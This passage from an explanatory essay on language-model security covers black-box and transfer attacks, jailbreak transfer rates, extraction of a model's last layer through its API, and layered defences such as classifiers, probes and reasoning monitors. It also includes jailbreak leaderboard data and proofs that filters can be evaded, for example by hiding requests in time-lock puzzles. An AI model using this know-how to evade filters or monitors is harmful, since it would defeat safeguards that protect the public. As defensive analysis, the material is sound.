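When the API returns only a label, the attacker has no confidence score to compare. Ilyas and Engstrom's team approximated one by adding noise to the picture many times and checking how well the label survived, which is why the attack in the last row needs so many queries. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already described another attack that used only the label and changed pictures about as little as attacks that use the gradient.

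Withholding the probabilities raised the number of queries the attack needed more than 200-fold but did not prevent it. Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google Cloud Vision, even though this commercial service did not publish its list of labels and returned scores that were not probabilities.

### Training a substitute

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by practising on another model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested this on MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted classifiers for customers. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a network on them without revealing its design. The network read 94.97% of digits correctly, and its API returned only a label.

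The researchers then played an attacker who had never seen the training data. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop's trackpad, had MetaMind label them, and trained a small network of their own, the substitute, on those labels. Because they had the substitute's weights, they could compute its gradient and use it to shift each digit in a direction to which the substitute was sensitive. They had MetaMind label the shifted digits and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 pictures after six rounds. The choice of pictures mattered, because substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn.

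The finished substitute read only 67% of ordinary digits correctly. Even so, MetaMind's network misread 78.72% of the adversarial digits made from it with the fast gradient sign method. A second substitute, which started from 150 digits in a standard collection, raised this to 84.24%. A substitute only has to make the same mistakes as the target, which turned out to be much easier than matching its accuracy. After 800 queries to each, the same approach made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits. These were easy targets, since reading digits is a simple task and the attacker could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

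Papernot and colleagues also compared hiding a gradient with making a classifier more robust. They trained one classifier on adversarial digits with changes of 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. Attacks that used its own gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time, while attacks made on a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern as a warning sign of a hidden gradient. A classifier trained on changes of 0.3 misread only 1.31% of the digits from the substitute. That figure covers only a single-step attack, but it shows that the protection came from robustness rather than a hidden gradient. Papernot and colleagues warn that if a defender only withholds the directions in which a model is sensitive, "these directions can be discovered by other means".

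Training a substitute becomes more expensive as the target grows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, estimates that only a handful of companies could have trained a substitute for GPT-3. An attacker today can skip most of that work by downloading a model stronger than GPT-3. Downloaded models had already made image classifiers much easier to attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined 20 ready-made classifiers with a little feedback from Google Cloud Vision and changed the service's top label for 91 of 100 pictures. It used an average of 2.9 queries per picture, too few for a query limit to be a useful defense. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than producing a chosen one.

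### Why attacks transfer

Attacks can also transfer between models of different designs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that both neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could stand in for every kind of classifier it examined except decision trees. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that some attacks transfer even between models that perform different tasks.

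Most explanations start from the idea that models trained for the same purpose learn much the same thing. The invisible patterns in photographs that several networks pick up independently are one example. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured another, the distance between two models' boundaries. They counted the independent directions in which changing an image of a handwritten digit would fool a simple network. They found about 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for pictures, the counts were about 15 and 2.

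Two boundaries that lie close together make transfer easy. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' tests, a digit had to move an average distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from that point. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63. But the attack moved each digit by 5, and

1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27,

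so it still overshot both boundaries by a wide margin.

Other work points to more specific causes of transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) emphasises the target model's own vulnerability and the substitute model's complexity. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) adds chance, because random choices during training shift a network's decision boundaries and so determine whether a particular example transfers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, still lists several rival explanations without choosing between them.

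Attacks do not necessarily transfer between models. Tramèr and Papernot's team constructed a version of the digit task on which linear and quadratic classifiers were both accurate and both easy to fool, but attacks on one did not work on the other. A model could therefore be easy to fool for anyone with its weights and still be fairly safe from attacks prepared on other models. That possibility is the best theoretical support for hiding weights, but only measurement can show whether today's language models come close to it.

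### Transfer between language models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that jailbreaks made on open models also worked on hosted ones such as ChatGPT (recounted in Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that such transfer now "works a bit less well". He thinks this may be because companies train their models in increasingly different ways, which makes it harder to find a good stand-in for a hosted one.

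Several measurements support his view. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that text optimised on a small open model succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the period of the original finding, but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) found almost the same rate on GPT-3.5, 82.9%, but only 12.2% on GPT-4. Using a more varied set of source models raised the GPT-4 rate to 22.0%, so an attacker can regain some of the lost effectiveness.

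The sharpest drop appears in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Injections optimised on a small Qwen model succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but under 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the Qwen targets has 235 billion weights, so size alone does not make a model safe. These results fit Gleave's explanation well.

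*JailBound* (2026) complicates the picture. It took jailbreaks made on Qwen2.5-14B and tried them unchanged on models from other companies.

| Target | Access | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hosted | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 41.2% |
| Gemma 9B | Open-weight | 43.9% |

All five targets come from a different training pipeline than the source, yet the hosted models resisted the jailbreak better than the open ones, so different pipelines cannot be the only reason. The hosted models may have had stronger safeguards, which is the first of the factors that Demontis and colleagues identified. The problem is still not solved, because a jailbreak works one time in five without any adjustment.

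*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) is stronger evidence against a general decline, because it found that conversational attacks developed on one open model transferred to leading hosted models at high rates. A plausible explanation is that optimised strings of text exploit details of a particular model, while a misleading conversation means much the same to all models. The studies used different requests and standards of success, so their percentages are not comparable. The hosted models they name are also well behind today's best.

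Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes one model a good stand-in for another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak attempts on each of 20 open-weight models and measured how alike the models were. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. If two models' lists for a prompt have 50 entries in common, they contain 150 different entries between them, so the similarity is 50/150, or one third. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model reliably worked on any model very similar to it, and also on some that were dissimilar.

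The next experiment matters more for an API because it relied on harmless answers, which a provider has to give everyone. Angell and colleagues trained one open model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. After this training, jailbreaks made on the imitator transferred better to the original. A filter on harmful requests would not stop an attacker from collecting the answers needed for this training. However, the experiment covered only three pairs of models, none of them hosted.

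Many companies build products by retraining a public model and hosting the result. Whether the retraining protects them depends on the attacker's effort. *Snare* (2026) found that even light retraining made attacks on the public model much less likely to work on the retrained one. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied attacks designed from the start to survive retraining, and found that the public model's weaknesses carry over.

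Weaker transfer helps the provider even if attackers have other methods. The provider can't see someone perfecting an attack on a downloaded model until they try the finished version on the API. If the attack doesn't transfer, the attacker has to search for one that works by querying the API, where every failed attempt costs money and the provider can log it. Such searches do work on language models, according to Gleave, but the provider has a chance to notice them.

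### What answers reveal about the weights

An attacker can fool the toy network without learning its weights, but a model's answers sometimes reveal facts about its weights too. A language model's last layer turns its activations into a list of scores, one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Suppose a tiny model has two activations, a and b, and a vocabulary of four words, which it scores as a, b, a + b and a − b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the scores are (3, 1, 4, 2). With a = 1 and b = 2, they are (1, 2, 3, −1). Every other list the model can produce is a weighted sum of these two. For example, (4, 3, 7, 1) is their sum. An attacker who collects many lists and notices that they are all weighted sums of the same two learns that the last layer receives two activations.

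In general, if g is the list of h activations and W is the last layer's table of weights, the scores are

z = W · g,

and however many answers anyone collects, the lists z vary in at most h independent directions. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, while h is typically a few thousand, so the pattern stands out clearly. The same lists also determine W itself, except that nobody can tell it apart from versions in which the activations have been mixed or rescaled and the weights adjusted to match. The toy network had the same ambiguity between 3, −1, 2 and 6, −2, 1.

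Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They found that ada and babbage had widths (values of h) of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed, and recovered the last layer of both for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. The researchers did not extract that model's full last layer, but estimated that doing so would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

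The researchers knew of no provider that returned the complete list of scores. The leak came from two optional features of the API, one that showed the probabilities of the most likely next words and one that let customers make chosen words more or less likely. After hearing of the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The changes had a drawback, since some customers had good uses for the features.

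Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. They also saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those are not linear, so the API still hid nearly all of the weights. The leak was more like an ordinary software flaw than most attacks on models are, because the researchers could explain exactly why it happened and the providers could restrict the features responsible without retraining anything.

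### A secret key or a secret design

Whether secrecy provides good security depends on what is kept secret. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces Kerckhoffs' principle to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that the enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used". Only the key then has to stay secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and each further bit doubles the work of guessing it. An owner who loses the key can instantly generate a new one.

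Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than keeping a key secret protects a cipher, although in both cases the general design is public and only the numbers are hidden. A new key has nothing in common with the old one, whereas a model retrained on similar data is likely to have many of the same weaknesses, and CSET estimates that training a model can cost as much as tens of millions of dollars. An eavesdropper can also learn practically nothing about the key from a good cipher's output, while four answers from the toy network were enough to reveal its gradient. The most important difference is that a codebreaker needs the one right key, while someone attacking a model needs only one of the many inputs that fool it and can find it without learning the weights.

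As a protection against adversarial examples and jailbreaks, hidden weights therefore resemble a secret design. When the danger is that someone will run the model unwatched or train its safeguards away, the weights are the thing being protected. Keeping them behind the API works as long as nobody steals the file or makes a good enough copy. CSET warns that a rival can train a capable imitation on a fairly small number of a model's outputs, so this protection is not complete either.

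Hall and colleagues acknowledge that hiding how a system works may make its flaws harder to find, because attackers first have to work out what they are facing. But they object to relying on secrecy, because doing so creates a false sense of security. CSET similarly rejects obscurity as a long-term strategy for language models but calls some opacity prudent.

Jain and colleagues propose judging defences of language models on the assumption that the weights stay secret, as ChatGPT's are. They point out that anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to drop its refusals, and so doesn't need an adversarial input. Separately, they propose limiting how much computation the attacker may use. They estimate that optimising an attack on a language model takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image classifier, because text comes in separate units that cannot be adjusted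 slightly, as a pixel can. The attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations. At that scale, a defence that multiplies the attacker's work is valuable even if it can be broken in principle.

That last point makes Kerckhoffs' standard very hard for a language model to meet, because its safeguards would have to survive the theft of the weights. A provider can still test its safeguards with full access to its own model and treat secrecy as extra protection. Secrecy makes an attack take more work, but nobody has proved a lower limit on that work, whereas cryptographers can estimate one for breaking a key. The number of queries needed to fool an image classifier fell from hundreds of thousands per gradient to about three per picture within five years, partly because later attackers had good public models to practise on and accepted any wrong label.

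## How well hosted models can be defended without being understood

Developers have made some hosted models much harder to jailbreak without first finding out why models are vulnerable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compares two models that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had attacked. The older one took about ten minutes to break with a jailbreak that was already public, while the other, released six months later, took over seven hours. The team still broke every model it tested. In a public contest, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better than weaker ones, so Davies attributes the improvement to the money and effort companies put into safeguards.

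### The layers of a hosted defence

A provider can stack several safeguards around the same model. The chatbot that must never name the culprit in a detective novel could have all of them.

In refusal training, the developer collects questions about the culprit together with polite refusals, and adjusts the model's weights until it answers similar questions in the same way. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic also has another model score replies against written principles, and that OpenAI trains one model to attack another and then trains the target to resist whatever worked. OpenAI's method resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that it uses a language model instead of a gradient to find attacks. Training works best on conversations like the ones it included, but it can include only a small share of possible conversations because their number grows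 exponentially with length.

Input and output classifiers, like those on Claude Fable 5, leave the main model unchanged. An output classifier could block a quiz whose answer key names the culprit, even though the request looked innocent. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can retrain a classifier much faster and more cheaply than the main model. But a small classifier may fail to decipher a disguised question that the main model can.

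Detectors that read activations, called probes, have less trouble with disguises because they use the main model's own understanding of the text. The simplest kind is a linear classifier that takes activations instead of pixels and raises an alarm if its total is above a threshold. If three activations are 2, −1 and 3, and the probe's weights are 0.5, 1 and 1, the total is

0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 3,

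and a threshold of 2.5 would trigger the alarm. Developers fit the probe's weights to conversations that they have labelled as harmful or harmless, so nobody needs to know what the activations mean. A probe costs very little to run, because the model has already computed the activations.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider can check this text without showing it to the user. Before composing the quiz, the chatbot might write that the answer to the third question is the butler. Gleave finds this check surprisingly powerful. His team can usually jailbreak the model, he said, but in its reasoning "it's really hard to get it to shut up" about the harmful thing it is about to do. If he could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the reply. The next layer he would add is training that makes the model reason about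 whether to refuse, which gives the monitor more to read.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges, such as a user asking dozens of separate questions about the same restricted topic. It can run after the reply has gone out, so it doesn't have to be fast. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic recently added, in which the system asks Claude after each reply to assess the conversation and give it a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The percentages leave out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed, and an attack that misleads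 the model about a conversation may also distort its assessment.

That last problem affects the whole stack. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing and 20% still get through. Gleave thinks a single well-made layer might catch 80% or more, but he has found that even layers with quite different designs tend to miss the same things. Probes may make this worse, because an attack that disturbs the model's activations can disable the probe along with the refusal. He would rather have a few strong layers than many weak ones.

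### False alarms and the safety margin

Harmful requests are rare, which makes even an accurate filter wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 99 harmful requests and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

harmless ones. Of the 10,098 flags, only about 1% are right. A provider that refused every flagged request would turn away about a hundred legitimate users for each abuser it stopped.

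Instead of refusing the 10,098 flagged requests immediately, the provider can send them to a slower, more thorough classifier. If that classifier also catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, it will flag 98 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so about half the refusals will be correct. The second classifier can be expensive to run because it reads only about one request in a hundred. In practice the gain is smaller, because both classifiers may flag the same harmless request, such as a history essay about anthrax.

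Providers can also choose how suspicious to be. A wide safety margin like Fable 5's catches harmful requests even when an attacker disguises them a little, but it also catches harmless ones. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, it classified the question as biology and switched him to an older model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but kept the ban on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

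A provider can keep a wide margin in biology because few paying customers ask about the subject and vetted researchers can get separate access. This is harder in computer security, where code that hides malicious software looks much like code for an ordinary device driver, and programmers are among the companies' most valuable customers. Gleave therefore expects developers to keep wide margins where they earn little and to need far more precise classifiers for programming.

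### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented of these systems. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic uses a language model to generate examples of both kinds in many styles and languages, and trains an input classifier and an output classifier on them. To cover a new kind of misuse, the company can change the list and generate new examples, without knowing anything more about how the main model works.

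Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks in automated tests succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. The paper reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Most attackers failed, but a skilled attacker could still completely defeat a system with a 4.4% failure rate in automated tests.

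*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) reports that the first version of Constitutional Classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by about 23%. That version also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, a difference that was not statistically significant in Anthropic's sample. Two kinds of attack could still evade it, partly because the output classifier judged each reply without the conversation that led to it.

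The successor reads each reply together with the conversation. Doing this for all traffic would take a lot of compute, so the system works in two stages, much like the example with a million requests. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a probe needing little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. The complete system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system uses one-fortieth of the compute of the conversation-reading classifier alone and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

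That is 500 refusals per million requests, compared with the 3,800 added by the first version. If only 100 requests in a million are harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals are mistakes. Most users would never notice these mistakes, but a microbiologist might run into them every week.

Hired testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and FAR.AI and government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of it. The testing was serious, but Anthropic chose the measures of success and published the results.

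### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The history of image classifiers gives good reason to distrust defenders' own figures, and the same problem has recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers for the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

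FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison is useful because it put rival companies' models through the same test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester picked another 500 by judgement. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it obtained detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% (54 of 72) of the requests in one area.

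| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and nearly half were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, another of the weaker models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber area alone at $24. Such prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

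The differences between areas suggest that models are better protected where developers have worked on safeguards. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four areas. Gleave said that developers had started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to mature. Chemistry is also harder to restrict, because international conventions list the agents openly and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses.

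Half of the requests were openly harmful, and the other half were technical questions that mentioned no purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of the openly harmful requests. Once a jailbreak worked, Gleave said, getting answers to these was hardly more difficult than getting answers to the technical questions. This failure matters even if attackers would try to hide their purpose, because, as Gleave points out, hiding it becomes difficult in a long project.

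The count is probably too low. Automated judges scored the answers, and a check against 600 human judgements found that they missed 23.6% of real successes, while wrongly counting only 2.3% of failures. If they missed the same share throughout, a jailbreak would have to work on about

0.75 / 0.764 ≈ 98%

of requests to be sure of reaching the 75% mark. Some very reliable jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted.

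However, the judges assessed the instructions for detail and relevance, not correctness. An earlier study found that a jailbreak could reduce a model's accuracy by as much as 92% on mathematics it had been trained to refuse. Newer research found almost no such loss in the latest models, so Timm and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making models less accurate.

The most important limitation of FAR.AI's test is that it omits attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them against every model and request would have cost too much. FAR.AI therefore calls the test a minimum standard, meaning that passing it does not certify a model as secure.

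### What zero successes in 1,000 attempts proves

Even within the pool of attacks that FAR.AI used, finding nothing does not mean that nothing is there. Suppose a share p of all the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks for a certain model. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss every one of them is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If 1% of the combinations work, the chance of a clean result is about 0.004%. If 0.3% work, the chance is about 5%. A clean result therefore lets a tester say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work.

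But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could each have had hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks in the pool even though this test found none. An attacker who can only draw at random would need over 300 attempts on average to find one, but an attacker who has some way of searching might need far fewer.

The expert's 500 combinations do not tighten the bound, because they are not a random sample. They are still useful evidence, because the same 500 worked hundreds of times on the other two models. Their failure on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflects the strength of those models' safeguards more than the weakness of the attacks.

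The 0.3% also applies only to this pool and to the models as they were that week. Fable 5 had just returned from its suspension, and about three weeks later Anthropic narrowed its safety margin in biology. The same combinations might not all fail against the looser version.

### Results from late 2026

Later tests measure attacks that are easier than a universal jailbreak. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models, and uses what they find to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

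| Model | Chemical | Biological |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These are low rates for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, then 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%.

Even the best of these models therefore gives a patient attacker an occasional harmful answer. One answer is much less useful than a method that works for every question, and a hundred attempts at getting help with chemical weapons give account monitoring many chances to detect the attacker. In Gray Swan's November contest, which covered 24 models, the rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The large gap between the best and worst defended models has persisted since FAR.AI's test.

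### Proofs that filters have gaps

Some limits on filtering remain no matter how much developers spend. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) considers a filter that judges from the text alone whether an answer is permissible. Such a filter fails if the model can write its answer in a code that only the user knows. It also fails when a user splits a forbidden request into innocent parts, and a better filter would not help, because each part is permissible on its own. The paper concludes that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, which includes controlling who may do what, and should not expect a filter to recognise every bad text.

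Both arguments rest on assumptions a provider can sometimes break. The provider can refuse to send text its filter cannot read, though this also blocks people with innocent reasons for wanting it. It can also check the model's reasoning, which is usually in plain language even when the answer is not. To divide a dangerous project into harmless pieces, a user must know what the pieces are and how they fit together, so this method helps experts more than beginners. Account monitoring might detect the pieces accumulating, unless the user spreads them over several accounts or buys access through a reseller. FAR.AI runs much of its research through a reseller, and Gleave doubts that the developers know who is sending the requests.

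In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker can write harmful prompts that a model can read but a much faster filter cannot tell from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a fixed amount of computation that extra machines cannot speed up. The attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, because providers want filters to be faster and cheaper to run than the model they protect. The proof assumes that these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Ball and colleagues also found a setting in which filtering a model's outputs is intractable, and concluded that filters outside a model cannot make it safe on their own.

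The theorem shows that some models cannot be protected by an input filter that has less computing time than the model. It doesn't settle whether today's models are among them, because the attack needs a model that will find the puzzle, solve it and follow the request inside. The proof also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, although running one could double the provider's costs. And a model that opens the puzzle must represent the harmful request somewhere in its activations or reasoning, where a probe or monitor might find it. Ball and colleagues' conclusion therefore supports defences that look inside the model. Critics of closed models also favour such defences, but the provider of a closed model can already look inside it.

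### Whether defence now has the advantage

Gleave worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers would keep the advantage. He has changed his mind about one problem, preventing detailed harmful assistance over many exchanges, which he told The Cognitive Revolution is "defense dominant with the right technologies."

His main reason is that this problem differs from fooling an image classifier. A classifier only has to make one mistake. A language model that helps with a weapon has to understand the project and keep cooperating for thousands of words, while neither the model nor any monitor objects. Suppose a monitor notices only 20% of harmful replies. If it had a fresh chance with every reply, a project that needed 20 replies would escape notice with a probability of just

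0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%.

This calculation overstates the defender's odds, because the chances of catching each reply are not really independent. An attack that gets one reply past the monitor will often work on the next, and a universal jailbreak is an attack that keeps working. But finding one has become difficult. Gleave said that his team needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models, and that some of the jailbreaks it finds would still lead account monitoring to ban the user.

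An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may also be unable to use it for long. Once the developer notices, it can retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. Gleave compares such jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Attackers can exploit a zero-day quietly against a few targets, but if they use it against millions, the flaw will probably be found and fixed. The comparison fits large criminal operations better than it fits someone who needs only one set of instructions, because the developer can't take back an answer it has already sent.

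The evidence supports Gleave's view for attackers with modest skill and resources who face the best-defended models, but not yet for governments or wealthy criminal groups, which can easily afford a few weeks of expert work. Gleave doesn't claim otherwise. Jailbreaks also become more valuable as models become more capable, so attackers will presumably spend more on finding them. Davies, whose team had seen attackers' methods improve with every advance in defence, said in December 2025 that developers were still a long way from solving the problem. The advantage also doesn't extend to every hosted model, as the $58 for Grok 4.5 shows.

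Gleave is also much less optimistic about requests with both good and bad uses. A provider can refuse almost everyone who asks how to spread anthrax, but not everyone who wants to find a flaw in a program. Some abuse will get through no matter how well the layers work, and he thinks society will have to prepare for it, for example by getting hospitals to update their computers within days instead of a year.

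### Why prompt injection is harder

Prompt injection lacks most of the features that help defenders against jailbreaks. The attacker needs the model to take only one wrong action, not to produce thousands of words of harmful help, and that action may look ordinary. Banning the account doesn't stop the attacker, because it belongs to the victim.

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude gave in to less than 1% of the injections that people had written for a Gray Swan contest, so developers seemed to have nearly solved the problem anyway. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether this resistance would hold against a stronger attacker. They built 100 situations in which an assistant carrying out a task comes across a planted instruction to do something unrelated. In one, an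 assistant booking a tutoring session is told to record someone's vital signs. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant took the specified action with almost exactly the right details.

Most of these actions were harmless, so the test better showed whether a model could tell whose instructions to follow. A model can refuse to steal passwords because theft is harmful, even if it cannot tell who gave the instruction. To resist a harmless instruction, it had to detect that the user had never asked for the action. Harmless actions can also add up to an attack. Ransomware, for example, lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals, all of which are routine operations on their own.

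In the test, a group of AI agents worked together to attack the models and learned from their failures. They got even the most robust models to follow planted instructions, and every model's resistance fell considerably when the researchers used more capable agents. Several open-weight models that do well on tests of general ability resisted poorly. Kurakin and colleagues had turned off the protections that Google places around its Gemini models, so the finished products may be safer than the results suggest. Still, the low rates in the contest depended partly on who was attacking, and attackers will get better help as AI models improve.

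Some defences against prompt injection limit what the assistant can do, whatever it has read. The assistant that summarised the lentil soup recipe doesn't need to send email for that task, so the software around it can block email until the user asks for it. This works even if the model is completely fooled, and the programmer who writes the rule doesn't have to understand the model. Such a rule is harder to write for an assistant that reads and answers incoming messages, because the user needs the same actions an attacker would want.

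## Which defence research needs the inside of a model

Premise 3 of the argument for open models, that building defences requires work on the inside of models, is true of only some defences. A researcher can write a software rule that stops an assistant from sending email without seeing the assistant's weights. Other defences change the model or read what it computes, and building them requires more than answers from an API.

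### Levels of access

Researchers with the least access see only the model's answers. Some APIs also return probabilities for the next word, which can reveal a weakness before it causes a failure. For example, two versions of the detective-novel chatbot may both refuse to name the culprit. But if the butler's name had a 0.1% chance of coming next in one and a 40% chance in the other, the second is much closer to giving the secret away.

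A provider may also offer fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The customer uploads the examples and the provider runs the training on its own servers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for the research centre CSET, describes OpenAI's service as of June 2025. Customers could choose among eight models and three training methods, upload up to 512 megabytes of examples and adjust three settings. They could see a few figures on the training's progress, but not what changed inside the model.

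Reading activations requires more access. Someone with the weights can do all of this, and can also compute gradients and alter any part of the model. Weights don't always come with the training data. None of the eight families of open models that Miller and colleagues studied came with its pretraining text, although models such as BLOOM and OLMo do.

| Defence | Least access to the protected model | Reason |
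| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering requests and replies | Answers | The filter is a separate program that reads text |
| Blocking actions the user did not ask for | Answers | The rule is in the software around the model |
| Randomised smoothing | Answers | The proof uses only how often each label comes up |
| Rejecting improbable strings of gibberish | Output probabilities | Another model's probabilities will also do |
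| Refusal training on new examples | Fine-tuning | The provider can train on uploaded examples |
| Probes | Activations | A probe is a weighted sum of activations |
| Adversarial training on activations | Weights | The trainer alters activations, follows gradients and updates weights |
| Switching off the parts of CLIP that read misleading labels | Weights | Someone has to find those parts and change them |
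| Removing poisoned examples before training | Training data | The weights do not list what the model learned from |

### Adversarial training on activations

A trainer can nudge the pixels of an image along the gradient but can't do the same with words, and there are too many combinations of words to try them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words and word fragments, so the number of possible inputs of just 20 tokens is

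50,257²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴,

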